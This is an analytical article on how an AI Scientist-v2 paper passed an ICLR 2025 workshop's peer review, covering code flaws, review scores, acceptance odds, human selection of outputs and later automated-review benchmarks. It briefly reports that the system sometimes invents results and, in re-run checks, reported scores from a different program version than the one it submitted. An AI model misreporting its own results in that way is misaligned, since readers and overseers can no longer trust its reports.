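Much of the program worked as intended. The team said the network's architecture was simple and appeared to be implemented correctly. Every expression in the printed setup has exactly three symbols, so the program can safely use the LSTM's last output to represent the whole expression. The correct answers are also reliable, because Python calculates them directly from the expressions.

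Sakana AI wrote that it reviewed the code to ensure that the results were reproducible. They were, judging by the attention experiment. When the team ran it with the original numbers, the network with attention scored 100%, as in the paper, and the baseline scored 85%, compared with 84% in the paper's text. That difference is about two expressions in a test set of 200. Lu and colleagues report that the system occasionally invents entire results, but these accuracies came from an experiment that the program had really run.

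## The team's verdict and its comparison of workshop and main-track standards

Despite all the faults they had found, the team thought the accepted paper was just good enough for the workshop and just short of the main conference. They gave it these scores in the written review:

| Criterion | Score | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3/5 (good) | Interesting idea, targeted experiments |
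| Presentation | 2/5 (fair) | Citations, imprecise description, overconfident interpretation |
| Contribution | 3/5 (good) | The penalty, the analysis and the ablations |
| Overall, as a workshop paper | 5/10 (borderline accept) | Reasons to accept outweigh problems such as limited evaluation |
| Overall, as a conference paper | 4/10 (borderline reject) | Problems such as limited evaluation outweigh reasons to accept |
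| Confidence | 4/5 | Confident, but not absolutely certain |

The reasons for the two overall scores are standard wording from a review form. Sakana AI wrote that the scores followed the guidelines of conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the field's three leading conferences. On the form the team used, a 4 and a 5 both mean a "technically solid paper", and the reviewer chooses between them by deciding whether the paper's problems outweigh its merits. The team saw the same merits and problems both times but judged the paper by a stricter standard for the conference than for the workshop.

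The labels "fair" and "good" also match the NeurIPS form, which graded soundness, presentation and contribution on a four-point scale. If the team used that scale, "3/5" should read "3/4", and a 3 was the second-best grade.

The workshop reviewers' average of 6.33 and the team's 5 are on different scales. A 6 on the workshop's form meant "marginally above acceptance threshold", while 5 was the lowest accepting score on the team's form. The team and the two reviewers who gave a 6 therefore all chose the weakest acceptance, and only the reviewer who gave a 7 was more favourable. Liu's 2/10 was much further from the team's verdict than the workshop reviewers' scores were.

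The team gave the papers on pest detection and label noise 3/10 by workshop standards and 2/10 by conference standards. These scores look hurried, because the team's reasons for them are word for word the same for both papers and include a complaint about duplicated figures. The label-noise paper does have duplicated figures, but the team's list of the pest paper's weaknesses doesn't mention any.

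The team concluded in all its publications on the experiment that none of the three papers met the main-track bar, but it was less consistent about the workshop. Sakana AI's announcement said that the papers "may qualify" for the workshop track because their ideas were interesting and original, though preliminary. A month later, Yamada and colleagues thought only one was good enough for the workshop, which fits the scores better.

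### Was the paper technically sound?

Yamada and colleagues call the accepted paper "technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop", though a few sentences earlier they concede that the train-test overlap "could significantly affect the reliability of the results". The written review, which contains the scores, does not mention the overlap.

The overlap makes it hard to call the paper "technically sound", even though the program ran and its accuracies were reproducible. Soundness also depends on whether the evidence supports the claims. Here the evidence came from a test that couldn't measure generalization, and the penalty tested was different from the one in the paper.

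On the team's form, a 3 is for papers with, for instance, "technical flaws, weak evaluation, inadequate reproducibility". The accepted paper has all three. Its technical flaws are the overlap and the misapplied penalty, its evaluation relies on a toy task, and its list of settings doesn't match the program. If the team had counted the code review in its scores, a 3 would have been easier to justify than a 5, and a 3 is a rejection even by workshop standards. The workshop reviewers' scores are easier to defend because their job did not include checking the program.

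Yamada and colleagues also write in the technical report's introduction that "reviewers" considered the paper technically sound but not yet rigorous enough for a conference. Neither published workshop review calls it technically sound or compares it with a conference paper. Unless the third reviewer did, this was the team's own opinion.

### Acceptance rates and the missing meta-review

To explain how the two standards differ, the team relied mainly on acceptance rates. The figures changed between publications, and so did the account of what would have happened if the team had not withdrawn the paper:

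| Publication | Workshop rate | Main-track rate | Would the workshop have accepted the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's announcement, March 2025 | 60–70% | 20–30% | The organisers could in theory have rejected it |
| Yamada and colleagues, April 2025 | 60–80% | 20–30% | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, March 2026 | 70% (ICBINB) | 32% (ICLR 2025) | "In all likelihood", according to the organisers |

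The earlier figures are typical ranges, while those in *Nature* are for the actual workshop and conference. ICLR's 32% is slightly above the team's range. NeurIPS was within that range in 2025, when it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, or about 24.5%.

The accepted paper ranked in roughly the top 45% of the workshop's 43 submissions, or about 19th place. In a later post about the *Nature* article, Sakana AI said it scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. At a 70% acceptance rate, the workshop would accept about 30 papers, so this one ranked about 11 places above the cutoff. At ICLR's main-track rate of 32%, only about 14 would get in, and the paper would have been rejected even against the same competition. Main-track competition would also have been stronger, because workshop papers are often preliminary versions of later conference papers.

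That margin makes the organisers' view that the paper would "in all likelihood" have been accepted believable. Yamada and colleagues slightly overstated this by writing that it "would have been accepted after meta-review", since organisers can overrule reviewers.

Organisers can also overrule reviewers in an author's favour. Sakana AI's announcement describes partly AI-generated papers that another group submitted to Tiny Papers, an ICLR track that aims to be inclusive. On average, the reviewers recommended rejection, but the organisers accepted the papers anyway. Sakana AI argued that its own result was stronger, which is fair, since all three reviewers gave its paper accepting scores.

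### What one acceptance in three is worth

Lu and colleagues conclude from the two failed submissions that the system can't yet consistently meet even the workshop standard. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was unimpressed by the accepted one. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, she says a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions.

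A simple calculation supports her. Suppose someone submits three papers to such a venue, each with an independent 70% chance. On average, 2.1 of them get in. The chance that only one or none gets in is

$$3(0.7)(0.3)^2 + (0.3)^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216,$$

or about 22%. At least one gets in about 97% of the time. Ordinary workshop authors would therefore nearly always match the team's result, and would usually beat it.

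But the result is also weak evidence that the system is worse than those authors. If each of its papers had a one-in-three chance of acceptance, the probability of exactly one acceptance would be 44%, a little over twice the 19% probability if each had a 70% chance. With one success in three attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

The individual reviews are more informative than the count. Both published reviews of the label-noise paper rate it a clear rejection, with confidence scores of 4 and 5 out of 5.

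Jeff Clune, one of the team's senior members, told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great". He found some of the ideas creative, but thought that the logic, writing and thinking did not fit together well. The attention experiment in the accepted paper's appendix is a good example, since the text contradicts the figure. Clune's assessment is close to the team's score of 5/10.

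### Selection by humans

The calculation above also leaves out the papers that the team never submitted. The system first generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. The team kept two ideas from the first batch and one from the second, based on how well they fitted the workshop, how interesting they might be and how much they differed from each other. They ran the whole system several times on each idea with different random seeds, read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

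Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, objected to this when the news site TechCrunch covered the announcement in March 2025. He pointed out that the team had used human judgement to pick papers that might get in. In his view, the experiment showed that humans and AI can be effective together, but not that AI alone can produce scientific progress.

The team answers that selection did not change the content. Yamada and colleagues compare themselves to a professor who decides which of many students' projects are ready for submission. They write that they could have avoided the last selection step by sending every paper to peer review, but did not want to. They also wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes, not how often it would. Lu and colleagues add that without the filtering, the same papers would still have existed among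 many others, at a greater total cost.

This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that humans partly wrote the paper. But Guzdial's point was about judgement, and recognizing which result is worth submitting is part of doing research. Selection also makes it hard to infer how good the system usually is. Suppose that each manuscript had only a 5% chance of being good enough for the workshop. The system produced 24 write-ups of the accepted paper's idea, and if their chances were independent, at least one would be good enough with probability

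$$1-(0.95)^{24}\approx 0.71.$$

A system that fails 95% of the time could still produce a paper that does about as well as the average workshop submission, if a careful reader went through all its output and submitted the one that succeeded.

Clune estimated that the system can produce a passable paper for about $140, and Schneider said that a graduate student might need a full semester to get a first workshop paper accepted. If the $140 covers only a single run, the comparison leaves out what selection required, including the discarded runs and the time several researchers spent reading manuscripts and checking code.

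Besides selecting the pest paper, the team downloaded its dataset by hand from Kaggle, a data science website, and cut it to a tenth of its size, because the system couldn't fetch a suitable one by itself. Yamada and colleagues disclose this in their appendix, but in the main text they write that all three papers were produced "without any human intervention or editing". The accepted paper didn't need this help because the system generated the arithmetic data itself.

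### A workshop for negative results

Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, raised a different objection in the same TechCrunch article. The workshop was about negative results and difficulties, and he said it was arguably easier to get an AI to write convincingly about a failure.

Sakana AI anticipated criticism of its choice of workshop in a footnote to the announcement. It wrote that it chose ICBINB for its broad scope, since most workshops focus on a single topic. It also defended negative results in general, arguing that researchers tend to focus on successful experiments and that science suffers when failures have no reliable place to be published.

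Cook would probably agree with that, having run a similar workshop himself, but it doesn't answer his objection. A negative result can be valuable and still be easier to produce, including by accident. If a bug stops a method from working, the experiment shows no improvement, just as it would if the method were useless. An author writing for a workshop on failures can publish that result as it is, and so has less reason to look for the bug than one who hopes to report an improvement.

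In the accepted paper, the program applied the wrong penalty, and the lack of improvement became the main finding. Train-test overlap, by contrast, more often makes a method look better than it is. A main-track reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence that the method was tested fairly, such as a task on which the penalty does help.

### The main-track bar since then

Nobody can openly repeat the experiment in ICLR's main track. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference has strict rules against purely AI-written papers. Authors who use AI must say how they used it, although Sui admits that conferences usually can't detect AI-generated text reliably.

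The closest case at another conference is a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. In 2025, Intology reported that the paper had passed peer review for the main proceedings of that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. The standard there was higher than ICBINB's, but humans verified Zochi's results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. The paper accepted at ICBINB also needed a thorough check of its results, more than anything else.

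Most other comparisons use automated reviewers, which are language models that grade papers, and The AI Scientist-v2 has done badly in them. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had it write 15 papers, three on each of five problems in computer systems, such as how to route data cheaply between cloud regions. An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer gave the papers an average of 2.5 out of 10 and accepted none. The average was 3.4 when counting only the strongest paper on each problem.

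The test did not suit the system, which its developers had designed for machine learning experiments. Most of its first runs trained neural networks instead of solving the given problem, and Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its prompts. None of 159 references was invented, but when Meng and colleagues re-ran the programs behind 12 of the papers, only 5 of the reported scores matched. In four of the other seven cases, the system had reported a score from a different version of the program than the one it submitted.

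ScholarPeer gave the 15 papers 3.1 out of 4 for clarity and 1.5 for soundness. The team had rated the accepted paper higher for soundness than for presentation. Given what the team found in the code, the opposite order, as in ScholarPeer's scores, would have suited that paper better.

Other tests from 2026 had similar results. In *MLReplicate*, a benchmark of six research systems, automated reviewers accepted none of The AI Scientist-v2's papers. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, both versions of Sakana AI's system had average scores between 1.00 and 1.87 out of 5. *FARS* compares a newer system's papers with those released by the developers of six earlier systems, including The AI Scientist-v2. None of the earlier papers reached the acceptance threshold of 6 out of 10. The paper accepted at the ICLR workshop was probably among them, since it is the team's best-known paper.

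Lu and colleagues got more favourable results from their own automated reviewer. When the system ran on recent models, the reviewer rated its papers, on average, close to borderline for a workshop. But this reviewer is lenient. When Lu and colleagues tested it on ICLR 2025 papers, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers, from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, was 17%.

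*ScientistTwo*, published in September 2026, describes a newer system of the same name. The reviewer ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the system's papers, but had rejected all 15 by The AI Scientist-v2. On average, the newer system's papers also scored higher than those accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. By this measure, AI-written papers reached the main-track standard about a year and a half after the workshop experiment. The scores don't show whether the papers' code would also pass a review like the team's.
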